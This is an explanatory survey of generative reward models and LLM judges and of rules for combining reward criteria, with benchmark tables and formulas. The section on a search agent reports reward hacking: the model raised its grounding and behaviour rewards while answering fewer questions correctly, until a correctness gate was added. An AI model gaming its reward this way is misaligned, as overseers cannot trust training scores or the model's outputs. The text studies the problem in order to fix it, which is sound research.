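One example in the RM-R1 paper is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first response lists 11 symptoms without explaining them, and the second explains seven. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, and chose the second response. A version trained without the first stage weighted relevance at 40%, left out accuracy and chose the first response.

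Chen and colleagues present RM-R1's judgement as the better one because it considers the content. However, one of its reasons was that vision loss is not typical of the disease, when it is a well-known complication. Putting accuracy first in a rubric therefore doesn't help if the judge model gets the facts wrong.

### Training RM-R1

In the first stage, distillation, the model learns to imitate written judgements from stronger models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 pairs and got roughly a quarter of them wrong. For each of those, OpenAI's o3 received the correct verdict and wrote a justification for it.

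The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs. RM-R1 writes a judgement $j$, and a rule compares its verdict with the label:

$$R(j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A penalty keeps the judge close to its starting point. For each pair, it writes seven judgements, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

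$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_7)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_7)}$$

Training makes judgements with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If five of the seven judgements are right, each right one gets an $A_i$ of 0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58. If all seven reach the same verdict, the differences from the mean are zero and the pair provides no training signal.

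This reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct. With two options, a judge that reasons badly will still be right about half the time, and in those cases training will reinforce the bad reasoning.

Before training, Chen and colleagues removed about 30% of Skywork's preference data, most of it mathematics and code. In the removed data, the rejected responses always contained a formatting marker that the preferred ones lacked. A scorer could learn to look for the marker instead of checking the work. This may be one reason Skywork's 2024 reward models did poorly on RM-Bench's reasoning pairs.

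### RM-R1 against models that score at once

Chen and colleagues built one set of judges from Qwen2.5 models. They built another from models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, and skipped the distillation stage for that set. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations.

| Model | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench overall | RMB | Average with RewardBench |
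|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 57.5 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 59.8 | 59.4 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 77.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B, one score | 65.6 | 56.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 7B, from DeepSeek's model | 83.9 | 56.2 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek's model | 91.8 | 74.1 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

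The 32B judges beat all three older models on mathematics and code, including one ten times their size. The 7B judges did no better than ArmoRM on average and led it by only 1.5 and 3.1 points on code; writing a solution first doesn't help a judge much if it can't solve the problem correctly.

A series of tests with the 32B Qwen2.5 model shows what each part of the method added on RewardBench:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
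|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted to judge | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics as well | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With task classification as well | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1, with distillation | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in Reasoning, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient alone. Rubrics had no effect on that category. Classifying tasks, so that the judge solves reasoning problems before scoring, added about two points. Distillation mainly restored the Chat score and slightly lowered the Reasoning score.

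A more direct test of written reasoning compared RM-R1 with a version of the same 32B model trained on the same data to give its verdict immediately. That version scored 90.9 on RewardBench, 75.4 on RM-Bench and 65.9 on RMB. RM-R1 scored 0.5, 3.7 and 7.1 points higher, respectively. Its largest gain was on RMB's everyday prompts, not on mathematics and code.

RM-R1's training also included reinforcement learning, while the judge that answered immediately was trained only by imitation. When both were trained by imitation on the same roughly 9,000 examples, written reasoning added 1.5 points on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB.

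### The same judge with thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their thinking first, so researchers can test both modes without changing the model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this on RewardBench with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They also gave the non-thinking judges four kinds of help: solved examples, a rubric, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a combination of several samples. These are the 4B results, with computation relative to the plain non-thinking judge:

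| 4B judge | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories | Average computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several samples combined | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

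Thinking raised the Reasoning score by 19 points. It corrected 16.6% of the verdicts in that category and made only 1.7% wrong that had been right. Combining samples from the non-thinking judge added less than a point, so it seems to have made much the same mistakes each time. Giving it the reference answer helped more, which makes sense if it mainly lacked a correct solution to compare with.

The rubrics did best on Safety, but they gave the judge part of the answer. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the one for dangerous requests states that refusing is correct. On new prompts, a judge would have to work out the correct behaviour itself.

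Results for the smallest model show that a judge needs some underlying ability to benefit from thinking. With thinking, the 0.6B judge's score rose from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning but stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety.

Thinking takes more than the average of 1.8 times the computation when the material is difficult. On Reasoning pairs, the 4B judge used 2.45 times as much computation with thinking as without it, and the 0.6B judge used 4.28 times as much. These totals include processing the prompt and both responses, which takes the same computation in either mode. The 4B judge's computation for generating output alone rose about sevenfold on these pairs, and generation is slow because a model produces its tokens one after another.

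The solved examples, however, may take less compute than the table suggests. If a developer uses the same examples every time, the model can process them once and store the result.

### Order and length

A judge that reads both responses together may change its verdict when they swap places. Nandakishore (October 2026) measured this in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, mainly studying a contrastive model, which chooses the answer whose numerical representation is most similar to the question's. That model hardly ever changed its verdict, but its accuracy was close to chance.

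The study also tested Qwen3-8B as a generative judge and an 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Changing the order of the responses changed the generative judge's verdict on 21.9% of items and the reward model's on 0.19%.

However, the generative judge ran in non-thinking mode and gave a one-line verdict of at most 64 tokens, without reasoning first. The 21.9% is therefore evidence about showing a model both responses and asking for an immediate choice.

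Reasoning reduces order effects but does not remove them. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, thinking raised the share of the 4B judge's verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped from 83.4% to 91.3% on average, and from 76.4% to 96.4% on Reasoning pairs. Harder material causes more reversals. On JudgeBench, Qian and colleagues found that a 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was consistent on only 72.0% of pairs, and their own JudgePanel on 82.6%. A developer can catch these cases by judging every pair in both orders, but that doubles the number of judgements.

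Nandakishore also found that when the right answer was the shorter one, the generative judge chose the longer, wrong answer 34.2% of the time and the reward model 8.2%. Length does not explain the whole difference, because the generative judge was less accurate in general. The study's other figures imply that the generative judge's error rate was roughly 14% to 19% when the right answer was longer, about half its rate when the right answer was shorter.

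Jayarao and colleagues had a language model pad the rejected responses, then checked whether a 4B judge kept its verdict. The judge kept it 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% of the time with thinking.

### Fast-Slow Thinking RM: reasoning only when unsure

Some verdicts don't need written reasoning. F/S-RM, which Wu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses one Qwen3 model for both fast and slow judgements. In fast mode, the first token it writes, A or B, is the verdict. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches it to slow mode, where it reasons before choosing.

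Wu and colleagues first trained the fast mode on 20,000 comparisons with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss. They then used reinforcement learning to train the slow mode, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted judgement.

The model always answers in fast mode first. Its main measure of confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts:

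$$C = |P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B})|$$

A second measure reflects how much probability the model gives to tokens other than A and B. The model reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. The threshold for $C$ is about 0.64. If the model gives A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.20, for example, $C$ is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, so whether the model reasons depends on the second measure.

These are the 8B model's results on RM-Bench:

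| Mode | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 75.7 | 64.9 | 82.7 | 93.1 | 80.3 |
| Slow | 89.4 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 94.5 | 88.2 |
| Hybrid | 89.2 | 74.5 | 83.6 | 94.5 | 87.9 |

Reasoning added 13.7 points on mathematics and 10.9 on code, but less than 1.5 on chat and safety. It also took about 230 times as long, at 27 seconds per case compared with 0.12 seconds in fast mode.

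The hybrid kept nearly all of the slow mode's accuracy while using 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench and 22% fewer on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, where it used reasoning on nine in ten pairs, it used only 6% fewer tokens. The average time per case there fell from 32.1 seconds to 29.0, so the method saves little on the problems that take longest to judge.

The confidence measures worked reasonably well. Across three benchmarks, slow mode could correct 1,523 of the fast mode's errors, and the hybrid sent 1,459 of those cases to slow mode. But it sent 61% of all cases there, and slow mode's reasoning led to the wrong verdict in 860 cases that fast mode judged correctly.

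Wu and colleagues calculate that a perfect choice between the two modes would score 90.3% on JudgeBench, far above the hybrid's 73.0%. That ceiling is less impressive given that a perfect choice between two independent coin tosses would score 75%.

This approach also depends on an accurate fast judge. Nandakishore tried a similar scheme with the near-chance contrastive model as the fast judge. To keep 97% of a stronger judge's accuracy, the scheme had to pass 92% to 100% of cases to the stronger judge.

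### JudgePanel: one model that writes out a discussion

Several language models can discuss a pair of responses before voting, but running them all takes a lot of compute. Qian and colleagues trained JudgePanel, a single 14B Qwen3 model released in August 2026, to write such a discussion by itself. Three imagined speakers first judge the pair independently. If they disagree, they discuss it, and if they still disagree, a final judge decides.

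JudgePanel's training data came from a panel of strong models that discussed 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare them. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the same verdict the person had given. They trained JudgePanel to imitate these discussions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

JudgePanel's own training uses a multi-objective reward that scores the outcome, the quality of the discussion, whether the discussion was worth having, and the format. The outcome part gives 1 for a correct verdict and partial credit for some wrong ones, such as 0.7 if most speakers were right before the final judge overruled them.

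The weights change during training. If a part's average reward is $\delta$ below its target, the formula for its new weight is

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,w + 0.7\,w\,(1 + 0.5\,\delta)$$

The outcome part starts with a weight of 5 and a target of 0.95. At an average of 0.75, $\delta$ is 0.2 and the weight rises to 5.35. For a part above its target, the weight falls more slowly, with 0.1 in place of 0.5. Adjusting the weights instead of keeping them constant raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench.

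JudgePanel came within about three points of the full panel on RewardBench and took about half the time:

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench | Time for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of several models | 260B in total | 94.5 | 2.9 minutes |
| JudgePanel | 14B | 91.3 | 1.5 minutes |
| Think-J, which reasons without a discussion | 32B | 90.5 | 1.0 minute |

The panel's discussions can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one published example, the task is to reduce one integer to zero by repeatedly subtracting a power of two plus a second integer. Response A lacks a necessary check, so when both integers are 3, it returns 1 instead of −1, the correct answer when the task is impossible.

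One speaker calls that check redundant and instead says Response A mishandles negative numbers, although the program rejects them. This persuades another speaker to switch to Response B, and the panel agrees on the right answer. Filtering discussions by whether their verdict is correct would keep this one as training data, and a judge trained to imitate it would also learn the false argument.

### Reasoning, backbone or training data

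The clearest evidence that written reasoning itself helps comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who used the same model and prompt with and without it. The formatting cue in RewardBench's mathematics pairs was present in both modes, so it is unlikely to explain the 19-point gain. F/S-RM shows a similar pattern on RM-Bench, where the cue is absent, but some of its gain may come from reinforcement learning, which trained only the slow mode.

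The backbone's earlier training also affects scores. Both 7B versions of RM-R1 write out their reasoning before they judge, but the one built on DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 16.9 points higher than the other on RM-Bench mathematics and 11.3 points lower on RMB, so its training in problem solving did not carry over to everyday prompts.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of reasoning it learns to write. Qian and colleagues trained the same 14B model by imitation on different material. It scored 76.3% on RM-Bench after training on verdicts alone, 77.6% after training on single written assessments, and 83.8% after training on panel discussions. Ordinary written reasoning added little over verdicts in this test. Reinforcement learning then raised the panel-trained model's score to 87.5%.

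Labels from checkable answers do not seem essential at this stage. JudgePanel improved greatly on RM-Bench even though its main training used people's votes on chatbot answers. However, its backbone could already reason about mathematics and code, and that ability may have come from training on problems with known answers.

Training on enough good comparisons can make up for much of the missing reasoning. Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model, which scores responses without writing out any reasoning, matches the F/S-RM model with the same backbone on JudgeBench. But Skywork's model was trained on 26 million comparisons, while F/S-RM was trained on 20,000 and scores 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench.

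None of these studies directly tests the value of training on checkable answers. A direct test would need four judges with the same backbone and the same number of training pairs. Two would learn from problems with known answers and two from people's preferences. In each group, one judge would write out its reasoning before answering and the other would answer immediately.

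## Rubrics and correctness gates in training, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 researchers began using generative judges to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and they returned to separate criteria, now written as questions for the judge. A rubric for a medical query might include whether the response names the right drug and whether it tells the patient when to see a doctor. Anyone can read these criteria, whereas the meaning of ArmoRM's heads depended on the ratings used to train them. Developers still had to combine the judge's answers into one number, and they increasingly tried rules other than a weighted sum.

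### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied the idea to medical and scientific questions whose answers a program cannot check. A language model judges the response against several criteria, and training uses the result as the reward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe the scoring. For each criterion $k$ the judge answers true ($z_k = 1$) or false ($z_k = 0$), and a true answer earns the criterion's weight $w_k$. In their own training, they divide the points by the total available:

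$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The denominator counts only positive weights, so a criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight and subtract points. An invented rubric for the equation in the first section shows how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Weight | Long, wrong response | Terse, right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final value is 17 | 5 | No | Yes |
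| The bracket is expanded correctly | 2 | No | Yes |
| The response explains each step | 2 | Yes | No |
| The response checks its result | 1 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This is still a weighted sum, so it has the limits described earlier. If explanation had a weight of 7 instead of 2, the wrong response would score higher, 8 points to 7.

The wording of the criteria matters at least as much as the weights. A rubric writer who knows the answer can put it in the criterion, as in "The final value is 17", so that the judge only has to compare two numbers. If the criterion were "the final value is correct", the judge would have to solve the equation, and a judge that made the same mistake as the response in expanding the bracket would give it full marks.

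A single reward for a long response also doesn't show which parts earned it. Zhang and colleagues therefore spread each criterion's points over the response's tokens. They use the gradient of the probability of the judge's verdict to calculate how much each token contributed to it, then convert these contributions into shares of the points.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, after training with the divided rubric reward, compared with 65.9 after training with an undivided one. The judge in training was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and a stronger language model graded the final responses against rubrics. The result therefore shows that the policy got better at satisfying rubrics as judged by another model. Dividing the reward can't correct a judge's wrong verdict, because it leaves the response's total unchanged.

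### CDRRM: rubrics from the differences between responses

A language model asked to write a rubric in one step tends to include criteria that make no difference. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that most examples in an existing rubric dataset had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few criteria at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

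Their method starts from pairs of responses with a known winner. A large Qwen3 model analyses each response on the dimensions that suit the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety, and must quote the passages that support its analysis. It then compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric that explains why one response is better. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge using it picks the known winner. They train a smaller model on 3,000 such examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

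This table compares three judges built on Qwen3-8B:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Rubric from contrasted responses | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 |

On RM-Bench, one-step rubrics added 0.3 points and contrastive rubrics added 11.4. However, the rubric writer sees both responses first, so the rubric may already contain the verdict. In one example, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a website. One response is a complete paragraph, and the other has headings and lists but breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric requires a complete summary and forbids headings and lists that the user did not request, which leaves the judge little to decide.

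Much of the advantage also comes from being less swayed by style. BR-RM, a generative judge of the same size that uses no rubrics, scored 85.0 on RM-Bench. It was slightly more accurate than CDRRM when both answers had the same style (87.3% against 86.8%) but less accurate on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (76.1% against 81.1%). CDRRM's rubrics therefore seem to help the judge ignore presentation more than they help it recognize a correct answer.

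CDRRM judges pairs and has not yet served as a reward for training a policy, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

### OpenAI's product of safety and helpfulness

OpenAI had trained earlier models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made them sensitive to wording. Its o3 model gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

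Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores the safety $s$ of the response and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$R = h \times s$$

A response with a severe safety violation scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might get a reward of 0.6. Llama 2's switching rule could not directly reward this extra helpfulness on prompts with a safety tag.

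Unlike a weighted sum, a product can rank a balanced response above two lopsided ones. In the earlier example, the response that scored (4, 4) has a product of 16, while those that scored (9, 1) and (1, 9) each have a product of 9.

Changes of scale also affect a product differently. Multiplying all the safety scores by 10 leaves the ranking the same, but adding 1 to every score can change it. For example, the product of (0.1, 0.9) is 0.09, which is lower than the 0.105 for (0.3, 0.35). Adding 1 to every score changes these products to 2.09 and 1.76, which reverses the order. A developer who multiplies scores therefore needs scales on which zero means "worthless".

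Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. But an automated grader found slightly more violations from the new model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful.

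Besides multiplying the two scores, OpenAI rewrote the policy on illicit behaviour and taught the model new kinds of response before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that the whole approach worked, but it doesn't compare multiplying the scores with adding them.

### MINT's minimum rule

*MINT* ranks responses by their lowest score. Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, present this as one end of a family of averages. For two scores $a$ and $b$, the family is

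$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes $\sqrt{ab}$, which ranks responses in the same order as OpenAI's product. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smaller of the two scores. A high score can offset a low score point for point under the average, less under the product and not at all under the minimum.

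The researchers tested the minimum on emotional support conversations and price negotiations. For each turn, the policy generated eight candidate replies, and a frozen Llama 3.1 8B judge scored each one for progress on the task and for emotional quality. The reply with the highest minimum of the two scores was labeled preferred, and the reply with the lowest was labeled rejected. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

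On 406 turns from new support conversations, the average of the lower of the two scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Task progress rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. In negotiations, where the starting model was already fairly balanced, the average minimum score rose less, from 0.583 to 0.657.

The gain did not always last through a whole conversation. When the negotiator continued from its own earlier replies, its lead over the starting model shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the minimum helps most when the starting policy is badly unbalanced.

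The experiments do not show that the minimum beats the average, because they include no policy trained on pairs chosen by the average. Training on the best of eight replies might have improved scores on both criteria under either rule. The same judge selected the training pairs and graded the results, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. Neither criterion measured whether a derivation was correct.

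### GDPO: normalizing each reward separately

The combination rule also interacts with the training algorithm. Like RM-R1's training, many of these methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which normalizes each reward within a group of responses to the same prompt.

Normalizing rewards within each group of responses can erase useful differences if the developer adds the rewards together first. Suppose each response can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If two responses in one group earn totals of 0 and 1, and two in another earn 0 and 2, both groups have normalized values of −1 and +1. Meeting both criteria then counts for no more than meeting one.

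GDPO, a method from January 2026, normalizes each reward separately and then combines the results. In the first group, the two responses differ on only one criterion, so their values are still −1 and +1. In the second group, they differ on both criteria, so their values become −2 and +2. Separate normalization also keeps a reward on a 0-to-10 scale from outweighing one on a 0-to-1 scale.

It has a cost when a criterion barely varies. Take four responses with these scores:

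| Response | Correctness | Style | Normalized after adding | Normalized separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | −0.55 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −1.15 |

With separate normalization, a style advantage of 0.02 counts as much as being the only correct response, even though that advantage may be only noise in the judge's scores. Weighting correctness more heavily after normalization would reduce the problem, but the developer would again have to choose the weight.

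### StructReward: no credit for steps without the right answer

Partial credit can help a model learn long solutions, but it can also reward a wrong answer for a few correct steps. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) prevents this with a correctness gate. It trains models on problems that combine images and text, each with a verified answer and a reference solution with checked steps.

A program compares the result of each step with the reference. Let $S$ be the share of steps that match. The other three quantities are each 1 or 0: $F$ for the required format, $C$ for a correct final answer and $K$ for a final answer that agrees with the last step. The reward is

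$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

When the final answer is wrong, $C$ is 0 and the whole step term disappears. The effect is clear from two responses that both have the right format and a final answer that agrees with the last step:

| Final answer | Matching steps | Reward | Reward if steps counted regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Right | 1 of 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

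A wrong answer gets at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25, so the formula always ranks right answers above wrong ones. Padding a response with steps that match nothing lowers $S$.

However, a correct solution that takes a different route from the reference may match no steps and earn only 0.35, and a solution with a false explanation can earn full credit if its intermediate results match the reference. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits and treat the step score as a training signal rather than proof that the reasoning is valid.

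Models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters improved by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points on average across four benchmarks. The training also included solved examples and exercises in spotting errors. The researchers tested removing some of those exercises but not the gate, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

### A search agent that gamed its reward

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes more directly what a gate can do. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a search tool. It measured correctness with F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer from 0 to 1.

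Verma also wanted the model to search well instead of guessing from memory. The initial reward was a weighted sum that added points for grounding, meaning the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages. It subtracted points for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

Early training went well, but the model then learned to earn points for good behaviour without answering correctly. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of new questions it answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88% by then, so training looked successful from the reward and behaviour scores alone. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that responses were running out of space and doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

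Verma then changed the formula instead of the weights. With $B$ for the weighted total of the four behaviour scores, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,B, \qquad g(F_1) = \frac{F_1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

The gate is the function $g$, which is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward for grounding, and a partly right one gets a little. According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking.

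A smooth gate gives graded values, which help because they let the algorithm distinguish a nearly right answer from a badly wrong one. Verma prefers it to a sudden threshold partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that reason is weak, since this kind of training never differentiates the reward.

Under the formula, the gate switches off penalties as well as bonuses, so a completely wrong answer earns 0 whether it took one search or 20. The penalty for excessive searching applies only when the answer is at least partly right.

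When Verma later removed the gate from an improved version of the training setup, the model did worse but did not collapse, so other changes had also made training more stable. A run that rewarded F1 alone collapsed at about step 600, with the model making far too many searches. Verma also tried GDPO, and the book's chapter on it is subtitled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

The size of the final improvement is uncertain. Two evaluations of the same finished agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

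The book also warns against using a gate on tasks that the model almost never solves. If F1 is near 0 on nearly every attempt, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the behaviour scores. StructReward has the same problem when all eight responses to a problem are wrong. Their scores can then differ only on format, and if the format scores are equal too, training skips the problem. Verma recommends training on solved examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

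### Four rules applied to one pair

Suppose two solutions, P and Q, have scores for correctness and style. P is wrong but well presented, and scores 0.2 for correctness and 1.0 for style. Q is right but plain, and scores 0.7 for correctness and 0.4 for style. With a correctness gate, the reward is the average of the two scores if correctness is at least 0.5, and zero otherwise.

| Rule | P | Q | Winner | P, correctness scores swapped | Q, correctness scores swapped | Winner |
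|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | P | 0.85 | 0.30 | P |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.28 | Q | 0.70 | 0.08 | P |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.40 | Q | 0.70 | 0.20 | P |
| Gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | Q | 0.85 | 0 | P |

With accurate scores, the average picks the wrong solution and the other three rules pick the right one.

The later columns show what happens if the judge mixes up the two correctness scores. P now has 0.7 and 1.0, while Q has 0.2 and 0.4. All four rules pick P because it scores higher on both criteria, and so would any other rule that never lowers the reward when a score rises. Changing the weights or threshold can't make these rules correctly pick Q.

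The gate also makes the mistake worse. Under the average, Q still scores 0.30, but under the gate it scores zero, so P's lead grows from 0.55 to 0.85. A gate gives the correctness score more influence, which is useful when that score is reliable but harmful otherwise. Nemotron was right on about 60% of RM-Bench's mathematics and code pairs. If a judge with that accuracy controls the gate, training will often reward polished mistakes and give correct work nothing.

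StructReward and Verma's agent largely avoid this problem because they compare answers with known ones, but the comparison can be too crude. If the reference answer is "John Adams" and the model writes "John Quincy Adams", F1 is 0.8 and Verma's gate opens to 0.55, about three quarters of its maximum, even though the model named the wrong president. When a new proof has no reference answer, a judge has to control the gate, and the judge's errors pass into the reward.

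### Reweighting a judge's criteria

The example separates errors caused by bad weights from errors caused by bad scores. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction in real judges. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each of 21 LLM judges chose an overall winner and separately compared the responses on 87 attributes, including clarity, correctness and level of detail.

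Across the collection, when two of the judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of their attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges compared two home workout plans. All of them found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found plan A more insightful, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall.

This suggested that changing the weights could bring a judge closer to a chosen standard. The researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons $\mathbf{d}$ fixed and learned new weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ for each dataset, using three quarters of its labelled pairs:

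$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d})}}$$

On the remaining pairs, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With six attributes, reweighting also worked better than putting those attributes in a rubric for three of the four judges tested, and the fourth did about equally well with either method. Such a rubric lists the criteria but lets the judge decide how much each one counts.

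The gains varied greatly between datasets. These are averages over the judges, calculated from the published results:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Test pairs | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 preference datasets | People or AI | 8,962 | +5.0 |
| MT-Bench, one of the 11 | People | 783 | +16.5 |
| HelpSteer2, one of the 11 | People | 724 | +0.1 |
| RM-Bench | Benchmark | 286 | About +29 |
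| PPE Best-of-K | Benchmark | 627 | +7.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Benchmark | 414 | +1.9 |
| JudgeBench | Benchmark | 154 | −2.4 |

On preference datasets, the weights evidently caused some of the disagreement with the labels. People who like detailed answers and people who like short ones can agree about which answer is longer, so changing the weights is the right way to move a judge from one standard to the other.

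The large gain on RM-Bench may not show that bad weights also cause errors in mathematics and code. Cao and colleagues explain that clear differences in style made the labels easy to predict in their sample of RM-Bench pairs. A model could therefore learn to favour one style and pick the right answer without checking it. The full benchmark prevents this by pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer.

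JudgeBench is a better test of reasoning because its right and wrong answers are about equally long and come from the same model. Reweighting lowered accuracy on JudgeBench for 12 of the 21 judges. Kimi K3, a very large model, lost 13.0 points, while a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 16.2. A strong judge's direct verdict can draw on any detail it detects in a solution. A weighted sum of 87 comparisons may lose some of that information, which would hurt weak judges less because their direct verdicts draw on less of it.

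The small average loss on JudgeBench is not strong evidence by itself. The method may have fitted chance patterns because it had only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, and one judge's accuracy on 154 test pairs has a standard error of about four points. In contrast, reweighting helped on PPE, whose Best-of-K labels come from objective correctness. That gain may have come partly from style, because the better responses in that dataset tended to be less verbose.

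When judges chose different winners, their attribute comparisons agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. The judges therefore often disagreed about which response was correct, not just about how much correctness should count. Changing the weights cannot resolve that disagreement, because at least one judge has the comparison wrong.
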